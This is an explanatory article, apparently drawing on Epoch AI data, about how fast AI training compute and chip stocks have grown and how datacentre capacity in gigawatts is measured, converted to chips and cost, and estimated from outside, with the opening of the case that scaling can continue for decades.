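# Will AI compute keep scaling for decades? The arguments, and how datacentre capacity in gigawatts is forecast

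## What compute scaling is and how fast it has run

Compute scaling is the practice of building and running AI models with more computing power each year. "Compute" here means arithmetic, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. Developers kept scaling because it improved their models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, attributes about two-thirds of a decade's performance gains in language models to increases in scale. Since 2020, the compute used for the largest language models has grown about five-fold a year, or some 10,000-fold in all.

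People who think growth this fast can last for decades often point to Moore's law, which described steady progress in computer chips for around half a century. Others expect a slowdown between 2028 and 2035, once money, chips or electricity run short. Both sides quote growth rates, but often for different things.

Developers use compute for training, which adjusts a model's internal numerical settings until it performs well on data, and for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests.

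### Three quantities that share a name

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ less than three years later. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Such figures usually cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu, also of Epoch AI, point out that developers also use compute for small-scale experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models, so developing a model takes much more compute in total.

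A company's installed compute is the number of operations per second its chips can perform. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so a company can increase it without buying more chips by running the ones it has for longer.

The world's installed compute is the same kind of capacity, summed over every AI chip in operation.

Because chips differ, analysts usually measure the two capacities in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The largest known AI datacentre, Colossus 2 in Memphis,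 holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents are based on paper specifications, and real performance can differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over one year, while its capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index of inference performance, had grown 4.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate the growth in capacity for that kind of work.

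"A company's compute" can mean the chips it owns or the chips it uses, and the two often differ. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud providers. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million.

### How fast each has grown

The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, and two Epoch AI articles from 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

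| Quantity | Unit | Level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | total FLOP | above 10²⁶ since early 2025 | about 5× since 2020 |
| Compute that one company uses (OpenAI) | H100-equivalents | 1.7 million, end of 2025 | about 4× in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| World's AI chips | H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold by the end of 2025 | about 3× in 2025 |

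The training figure has the longest record behind it, but growth has not been steady. Epoch AI looked at models from 2010 to May 2024 and found that the training compute of the ten largest at any moment grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but only about 4.2-fold a year after a break around 2018. Its tentative explanation is that early experiments used far less compute than the available hardware allowed, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. The recent rate also depends on which models are counted, and drops to 3.3-fold a year if they include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute simulating games.

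Epoch AI summarised the growth in training compute as "4 to 5 times a year" and checked this against history. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4 times a year gives a largest model of 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between them. This is a weak test, since GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the rate. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 could have chosen any rate from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

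Epoch AI's data on closed frontier models, whose makers don't publish the technical details, is also limited after early 2025. The five-fold rate may well still hold, but for the leading models of 2026 it is an extrapolation that nobody outside the companies can check.

The best evidence for a single company comes from OpenAI, the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Its electrical power capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million (90% range 1.25 to 2.2 million). According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against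 $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about four-fold a year and OpenAI's about three-fold.

Some world figures measure the total stock of chips and others measure quarterly sales, so they need more care. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, which is consistent with the chips added that year having 2.7 times the computing power of those added in 2024. If 20 million H100-equivalents is three times the total a year earlier, buyers added about 13 million in 2025 and about 5 million in 2024. That leaves less than 2 million from before 2024, so the stock must have grown almost four-fold that year. When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows too, but later.

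Sales growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew about six-fold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its older estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the 2023 surge. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those in 2025, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold this year, close to the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity that Epoch AI reported in November.

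The 20 million figure counts all the chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The tally does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because so much of the stock is recent.

The three rates cannot all continue indefinitely. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so a five-fold annual rise in total FLOP means the computing power used for the largest runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. This is faster than the world's stock of chips is growing, and the largest runs and the companies that carry them out are taking a rising share of that stock. Their share can still grow, since the five best-equipped American laboratories together probably used less than half of the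 world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it cannot exceed 100%.

### The factors behind training compute

A model's training compute is the product of what the developer spends on the chip cluster, how much computing power each dollar buys (hardware price-performance), how long the training run lasts, and the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The last factor has changed little.

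Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in compute. Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget for chips, buys chips with 1.5 times the computing power per dollar, and trains for 1.5 times as long. Its new model gets 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 times the compute of the old one, compared with 3 times if the gains were simply added.

Epoch AI measured the factors for the ten largest models at any time since 2018, restating the first two as the number of chips and the speed of each chip. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, chip speed 1.41-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. This gives the finding that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth (33%), while more chips supplied about 41% and faster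 chips 27%. Multiplied together, the three rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because the records for many models lack at least one of the three numbers. Among models with all three, the product was 4.3-fold.

Growth measured in dollars matters more for how long scaling can last, because budgets and chips have different kinds of limits. The study of compute thresholds put growth in training compute at 4.6-fold a year, including a factor of about three from growth in spending on the largest cluster. Spending is therefore the largest factor by a wide margin.

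Some published cost figures already account for the length of a training run, so adjusting for length again would double count it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calculates the cost of a run by spreading the cost of the cluster over its useful life and charging the run for the portion it uses, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. *Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, which is close to the measured growth of training compute. Multiplying by a further 1.4 for longer runs would overestimate it.

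### Why training runs cannot lengthen for ever

Longer runs are the cheapest way to raise training compute, because they need no additional chips. They also have the clearest limit, because a run commits its developer to the chips and methods available at the start while both keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and that chips give about 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar each year. At those rates, a dollar of computing time goes about four times as far after a year's wait.

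If a laboratory wants a model ready by a fixed date, starting earlier gives it more days of computing, but each day is worth less. For a run that lasts L years, the useful result is proportional to L divided by 4.05 raised to the power L, where 4.05 is 3 × 1.35. This peaks when L is one divided by the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 0.71 years, which is the 8.6 months that Epoch AI gives as its central estimate.

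By the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves only about 6% less than a run of the best length, so a developer with good reasons could go past nine months and lose little. But a seventeen-month run achieves about a quarter less than a run half that length. The best length depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI puts that pace at two-fold to six-fold a year, and the formula gives a best length of about twelve months at the slow end and under six at the fast end.

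Among the 38 models with known training durations, runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and the other factors kept their pace, growth in training compute would slow from five-fold to roughly 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading one run over several datacentres, but either way someone would have to pay for a larger share of the growth.

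### Moore's law as a precedent

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* in the magazine *Electronics*. He observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had doubled about every year. He expected the number to keep doubling at that rate for at least ten years and to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to say that the doubling would soon take about two years.

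People now use "Moore's law" for at least three trends. One is growth in the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) on each chip. Another is the falling cost of a transistor, which was central to Moore's original argument. The loosest use refers to growth in the amount of computing that a dollar buys, which depends on much besides transistors, including how designers arrange them and how many digits the chip uses for each number. One trend can continue without the others. For example, a manufacturer can put more transistors on a chip by making the chip larger, without making each transistor cheaper. People dispute whether any of the three trends still holds.

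Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is growth of 1.41-fold a year, which multiplies the starting point about 33 million times over fifty years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, a rate that produces the same increase in about twelve years. Moore's law gave buyers more for the same money, whereas most of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more. Of the factors in the five-fold growth, only hardware price-performance resembles what Moore described, and it has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, near his 1975 pace.

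## How datacentre capacity is measured in gigawatts

A watt measures the rate at which a machine uses electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). A datacentre that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The owners of AI datacentres usually give their capacity in gigawatts, and so do the laboratories that rent them. OpenAI disclosed its own capacity this way and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

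The industry measures datacentres by power because their chips change while their power supply stays much the same. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that an AI server lasts about five years, so a building can outlive several generations of them. A site's owner asks the local utility for a maximum amount of power, and that maximum limits what the owner can run there, whichever chips it buys. Power is also a useful measure because grid connections are scarce. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the shortage has held AI companies back and that they have turned to on-site generation, typically gas turbines. xAI used on-site generation to bring a 140 MW datacentre into operation in 122 days.

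Gigawatt figures are hard to compare because people measure them at different points. Smith and colleagues note that "power capacity" can mean either the computing load a building can serve or the larger amount its owner has asked the grid to supply. Other analysts count the power for the whole facility, or only for the chips. For the same set of machines, the largest of these figures can be about three times the smallest.

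### From the chip to the power station

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that packs 72 AI chips into one rack, shows how the power adds up. Each chip has a rated power of about 1,200 watts. The server around it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips, which bring the total to 1,833 watts per chip. Switches that connect the servers to each other, and machines that manage them, raise it to 2,090 watts, which is the IT power. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion then bring the facility power to between 2,500 and 2,900 watts per chip.

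| Level | What it adds | Ratio to the level above | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | – | – | 1,200 |
| Server | ordinary processors, storage, links between chips | 1.53 | 1,833 |
| IT power | network switches, management machines | 1.14 | 2,090 |
| Facility power | cooling, lighting, conversion losses | 1.2 to 1.4 | 2,500 to 2,900 |
| Grid connection | spare capacity and design margins | roughly 1.4 | 3,500 to 4,100 |

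Epoch AI calculates that an AI datacentre at full load draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips. This figure is the product of the ratios from chip to facility, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4, where 1.4 is the ratio for the facility. The chips therefore account for about 40% of the datacentre's power draw at full load.

The ratio for the grid connection is the least certain. Smith and colleagues estimate that American datacentres use about half of their connection capacity on average, because operators keep spare equipment in case of failures and have to take some out of service for maintenance. Epoch AI finds that AI datacentres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their facility power. If a site averages 70% of its facility power and 50% of its connection, the connection must be 1.4 times the facility power. This is a rough guide, because the first estimate covers every kind of datacentre in the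 United States and the second covers only large AI sites.

A utility does not need to build a gigawatt of generation for each gigawatt of connections, because its customers do not all draw their maximum at once. However, a site that relies on its own gas turbines may need more than a gigawatt of them to supply a gigawatt reliably, since some will be out of service at any given time.

### Peak PUE and average PUE

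Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power a whole facility uses divided by the power its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.4, a site uses 0.4 watts on cooling and other overheads for every watt that reaches the IT equipment.

Operators normally report average PUE, which is the facility's energy use over a year divided by that of its IT equipment. Peak PUE is the same ratio for maximum power. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT equipment and needs another 40 MW for cooling and losses on the hottest afternoon of the year. Its peak PUE is 1.4. If the computers average 70 MW over the year and everything else averages 20 MW, its average PUE is 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29. The site still needs a 140 MW supply, so capacity calculations should use peak PUE.

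Published PUE averages vary a lot. Google reported 1.09 across its datacentres in 2025. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52, from a sample that includes many older buildings, and 1.3 or lower for new, very large facilities. For peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site.

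Epoch AI's PUE of 1.4 may be a little low for the sites it describes. It is the average of two figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the Uptime Institute's surveys collect annual averages. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than average PUE because hot days demand more cooling. Using an average PUE in place of a peak PUE causes larger errors. Dividing a gigawatt of facility power by Google's average of 1.09 gives 917 MW of IT power, 10% more than the 833 MW that a peak PUE of 1.2 gives.

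### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Gigawatts measure capacity, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy a site uses over time. A site that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour, and a terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year.

Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, estimates that all the world's datacentres, including those that do no AI work, used 447 TWh in 2025 and had a "power demand" of 104 GW that year. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, 447 TWh is an average of 51 GW, about half of the 104 GW.

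Several things could explain the gap. Servers seldom run at full power. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at about 80% of maximum power when training models, but at about 20% when answering users' requests by 2030. Owners size their cooling for the hottest day, keep spare equipment, and open buildings before they have filled them with servers.

Low utilisation alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If all datacentres drew 60–80% of their facility power, as large AI sites do, an average draw of 51 GW would imply 64 to 85 GW of capacity, still 19 to 40 GW short. Datacentres that run ordinary business software may well draw a smaller share, which would narrow the gap.

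Gartner's press release doesn't define "power demand". It can't mean average demand, which the energy figure puts at 51 GW. Average demand is about half of Gartner's power figure, which matches what Smith and colleagues estimate for the use of grid connections, so Gartner may be counting something close to the power that datacentres have reserved. The ratio is also steady, at 49% for 2025, 49% in Gartner's forecast for 2026 and about 47% in its forecast for 2030. Gartner may have calculated one series from the other, in which case the gigawatt figures are not separate evidence about how much capacity exists.

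Smith and colleagues show this conversion explicitly. Their main forecast for the United States in 2030 is 649 TWh, an average of 74 GW, which they divide by an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 148 GW of grid connections. In one alternative scenario, the same servers are busier and use more power when idle. Electricity use rises to 782 TWh, but capacity stays at 148 GW because busier servers don't need a bigger connection. Two forecasts can therefore give the same capacity but differ by a fifth in electricity use.

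### What one gigawatt contains

Epoch AI publishes the formulas that it uses to convert power into chips, computing power and money:

- IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
- number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × 1.74)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × H100-equivalents per chip
- capital cost = IT power in GW × $38 billion

The 1.74 combines the server and IT ratios, 1.53 and 1.14. A GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. For one gigawatt of facility power filled with these chips, the formulas give:

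| | Peak PUE of 1.2 | Peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 833 MW | 714 MW |
| GB200 chips | 399,000 | 342,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.01 million | 0.86 million |
| Capital cost | $31.7 billion | $27.1 billion |

The site with the lower PUE costs more because the same gigawatt supports more servers. Both sites cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. Of the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. A laboratory that rents the capacity pays a yearly fee instead of these upfront costs.

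Epoch AI has published three costs per gigawatt, which differ almost entirely because each uses a different measure of power. When it launched its datacentre database in November 2025, it gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to the $38 billion it uses now. Dividing again by a peak PUE of about 1.3 gives $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, its usual rule of thumb. A reader who saw the $44 billion and $30 billion figures in different articles might wrongly conclude that the price had fallen by a third.

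Epoch AI applies the $38 billion average regardless of which chips a site uses or when it opened. Actual costs depend on negotiated chip prices, local wages and tax relief.

Companies don't always specify whether the gigawatts they report are IT power or facility power. OpenAI didn't for the 1.9 GW it reported for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote it and partly because 1.9 GW of facility power implies just over a million H100-equivalents, which seems too few. Epoch AI's estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 also supports IT power. It gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million implied by 1.9 GW of IT power.

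### Why the same gigawatt holds more compute each year

Each new generation of chips performs more operations per watt. An H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power once its share of the server and network is included. A GB200 chip needs 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt of IT power can therefore run about 688,000 H100s, or enough GB200 chips to do the work of about 1.21 million H100s, which is 76% more.

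Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the long-run improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. OpenAI's fleet improved at a similar rate, from about 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2024 to about 920,000 a year later, an increase of 43%. At 40% a year, a gigawatt of new chips installed in 2028 would provide nearly four times the compute of a gigawatt installed in 2024, so forecasts in gigawatts show slower growth than the same forecasts in compute.

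Better efficiency also makes compute cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so it can use one price per gigawatt for every generation. At $38 billion per gigawatt, an H100-equivalent costs about $55,000 in a datacentre full of H100s and $31,000 in one full of GB200s. If the price per watt stays flat, compute can get cheaper only as fast as chips become more efficient.

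### How outsiders measure a site

Because owners disclose so little, Epoch AI estimates the IT power of each site. Its analysts find sites through company announcements, local news and satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had datacentres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then confirmed the owner by comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. They can tell a datacentre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units and backup generators and its electrical substation.

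The most widely available estimate of a datacentre's power comes from its cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, based on its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI multiplies this by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity, then divides by a "cooling overhead" to get the IT power, because some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the IT power by peak PUE gives the facility power.

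A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The model isn't always that accurate. Under manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the predicted figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. That is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the analysts adjusted the model using some of the same comparisons after their first attempts produced larger errors.

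Permits provide a second source. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often buy enough generators to cover the site's peak power, but some buy far fewer, especially at the largest AI sites. A permit may also describe a plan that the owner has since changed.

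Counting chips is the most reliable method but the hardest to use, because owners seldom publish the number. When they do, analysts multiply it by the server power per chip and by 1.14 to get IT power. Otherwise, they estimate the site's compute from its IT power, guessing the type of chip from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the site opened.

At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, the methods gave similar results. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's facility power, some from reported capacity and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest, which is a narrow spread for estimates made from outside the site.

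Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows how the cooling model can fail. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers there for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. A cooling tower removes a lot of heat per fan (about 15 MW at Omaha), so mistaking another kind of unit for a tower inflates the estimate. The analysts caught this error because the estimate was so high, and they might have missed a smaller one.

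Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. There is therefore an 80% chance that a site it puts at 1,000 MW has between about 710 and 1,400 MW. The method also misses some buildings. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

The database grew from 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025 to 99 sites in several countries about a year later. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the compute in operation worldwide as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30–79%. The range is wide because the world total is also an estimate. Most of the missing compute is probably in datacentres below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

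### The largest sites and how fast they grow

The five largest AI datacentres by IT power, as Epoch AI estimates them, have very different amounts of compute per megawatt.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
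| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are about as efficient as Nvidia's H100. It draws a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less compute.

The order of the largest datacentres changes often. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. The estimates are also too uncertain for anyone outside the companies to be sure which of the two is bigger.

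According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of these rates implies that compute per watt grew 1.4-fold a year, in line with the 40% annual trend in efficiency. Growth was slower over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, when, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their power needs doubled each year.

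The sites now under construction would not keep up that pace. Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site it tracks, to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is 1.8 times the size of Colossus 2 today, but doubling every ten months would require about 3.5 times. A larger site could still be finished by then, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and the fastest builders go from empty land to a working datacentre in under two years. Companies can also link several sites for one training run. But unless someone starts a much larger project in the next few months, growth in the power of the largest single site will slow by 2028.

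### The world total from chip sales

Epoch AI calculates the world total from chip sales, because adding up known sites would miss about half of the world's AI chips. It estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold since 2022, mainly from their financial reports, and multiplies each number by the chip's rated power. It then multiplies the sum by 2.5, rounded from the 2.44 ratio of facility power to chip power. Epoch AI concluded that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

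This is the facility power needed to run every chip at full load at once, which never happens. It also includes chips still waiting to be installed. Excluding those, assuming a one-quarter installation delay, gives at least 24 GW. The multiplier comes from one Nvidia system and would be smaller for Google's datacentres, which have a low PUE. Epoch AI also extrapolated some of the sales for the last quarter of the year.

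On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used the same sales data to estimate that the chips would draw "over 10 GW", before counting the overheads of servers and datacentres. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the figure without that qualification. Eight days later, Epoch AI published the 30 GW estimate. Dividing 30 by 2.5 gives 12 GW of chip power, so the two estimates are consistent, but a reader who saw both could easily think that capacity had tripled in a week.

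Comparisons with cities add to the confusion because some use average consumption and others use peak demand. Epoch AI described the 10 GW as about twice New York City's average consumption, which puts the city at around 5 GW. Its datacentre page compares the 20.4 GW combined facility power of the 99 sites it covers with the city's peak demand of 11 GW. Peak demand is the fairer comparison for a capacity figure.

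Gartner's energy figures are a rough check on the 30 GW. Running at full power for a year, 30 GW of capacity would use 263 TWh. Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025, or about 147 TWh with a proportionate share of cooling and other infrastructure. That is 56% of the maximum, which is plausible for a fleet that averages 60–80% of its capacity when running and received many of its chips during the year.

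There are two ways to estimate the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2026. The first scales up from Epoch AI's 99 sites, which have 20.4 GW of facility power. If they hold 46% of the world's operating compute, the world has about 44 GW, or 26 to 68 GW across the 90% range for coverage. This treats a share of compute as a share of power, which is only roughly right. The second uses chip sales. The world's 8-bit computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold over the past year while efficiency improved about 1.4-fold, so power should have grown about 1.9-fold, from 30 GW to roughly 55 GW. This figure should be higher than the first because it includes chips not yet installed in a datacentre. The best estimate of operating capacity is therefore around 45 to 50 GW of facility power, of which perhaps 35 GW is IT power.

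## The case that scaling can continue for decades

People who expect compute to grow for decades rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from several of them, it has five premises:

1. Training compute has grown exponentially since 2010, through several changes of chip and method.
2. The growth comes from several trends that multiply, so the total can keep rising when one of them slows.
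3. Chip engineers have repeatedly replaced techniques that reached their limits, and the money in AI gives them more reason to do so again.
4. Computing gets cheaper as manufacturers produce more of it, so growth lowers its own cost.
5. More compute makes AI more useful, and useful AI enlarges the economy that pays for the compute.

From these they conclude that growth in compute can last for decades, as Moore's law did.

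### Several trends at once

In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued that people misjudge exponential growth because they evolved to expect linear change. He pointed out that training the largest AI models took about 10¹⁴ FLOP when he began working in the field in 2010 and now takes more than 10²⁶, a trillion times as many. The essay calls this quantity "training data", but FLOPs measure compute, and Suleyman called it training compute in a post on X.

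A trillion-fold increase over 16 years averages 5.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's measured rate since 2010, 4.4-fold a year, would give an increase of about 20 billion-fold over the same period. The difference probably comes from the choice of starting point, because early systems varied enormously in size.

Suleyman expects another 1,000-fold growth in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. Effective compute counts better software as well as more hardware, so an algorithm that needs half the arithmetic doubles it. His forecast requires growth of about 12.6-fold a year from the date of the essay, a little slower than recent trends. Training compute has grown about five-fold a year, and by Epoch AI's estimate better algorithms add another three-fold a year. Over the same period, those rates would multiply training compute by 80 and algorithmic efficiency by 20, or 1,600-fold in all.

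The forecast therefore doesn't require growth to accelerate. Most of the 1,000-fold increase can come from software and longer training runs, so it implies much smaller growth in chips and electricity. Because the growth rates are multiplied together, slightly slower growth in each greatly reduces the total. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved two-fold, both of which fit Epoch AI's figures, the total increase by the end of 2028 would be about 220-fold.

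Suleyman also suggests that the world might add 200 GW of compute capacity a year by 2030. Chip sales imply that buyers are adding about 25 GW in 2026, so annual additions would have to grow 1.7-fold each year for four years to reach his figure. The world total would then be nearly 500 GW. The consulting firm Bain is much more cautious, and its *Technology Report* says the world might need 200 GW in total by 2030.

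### The trend to 2030

The best-documented case for continued growth is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It extrapolates current trends, but only to 2030, and looks for anything that would break them.

If training compute keeps growing four- to five-fold a year, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 1,000 times as much as the largest models of 2025. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would need more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic. The chips and other hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion and draw about 10 GW.

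Epoch AI finds no obstacle that clearly prevents continued scaling. It accepts that developers may use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030, since language-model training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. Images, video and audio might increase the available data ten-fold or more. Models can also produce training data. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day (a token is a chunk of text, often part of a word). That is some 36 trillion a year, a large amount compared with the 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is less certain how much models can learn from such data.

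Inference might also compete with training for chips. Epoch AI replies that a model trained with ten times the compute can do the same work with about a tenth of the inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could therefore get the same results from 10 units of each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. This gives developers a reason to increase both together.

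Epoch AI treats investment as the main uncertainty. In 2025 it found that the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers matched the trend until 2028. For the last two years of its forecast, it relies on AI revenue continuing to grow two- to three-fold a year. Epoch AI expected the world's installed compute to grow 2.3-fold a year, but it roughly tripled in 2025.

### The record of failed predictions

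The case for scaling past 2030 draws on the history of chips. People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for almost as long as the law has existed. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* quotes a joke by Peter Lee of Microsoft Research that the number of people predicting the law's death doubles every two years. In *When the death of Moore's Law*, the chip analyst G. Dan Hutcheson says his own record on the question is 38 to 0.

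Predictions of an end to chip progress failed because engineers kept finding substitutes for methods that had reached their limits. Manufacturers use light to draw circuits on silicon, and they switched to ultraviolet when the light they were using could draw no finer lines. Progress was then "supposed to stop at 0.25 microns", a quarter of a thousandth of a millimetre, according to *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, a report of remarks by Gordon Moore. Engineers went on to draw lines narrower than the wavelength of the light.

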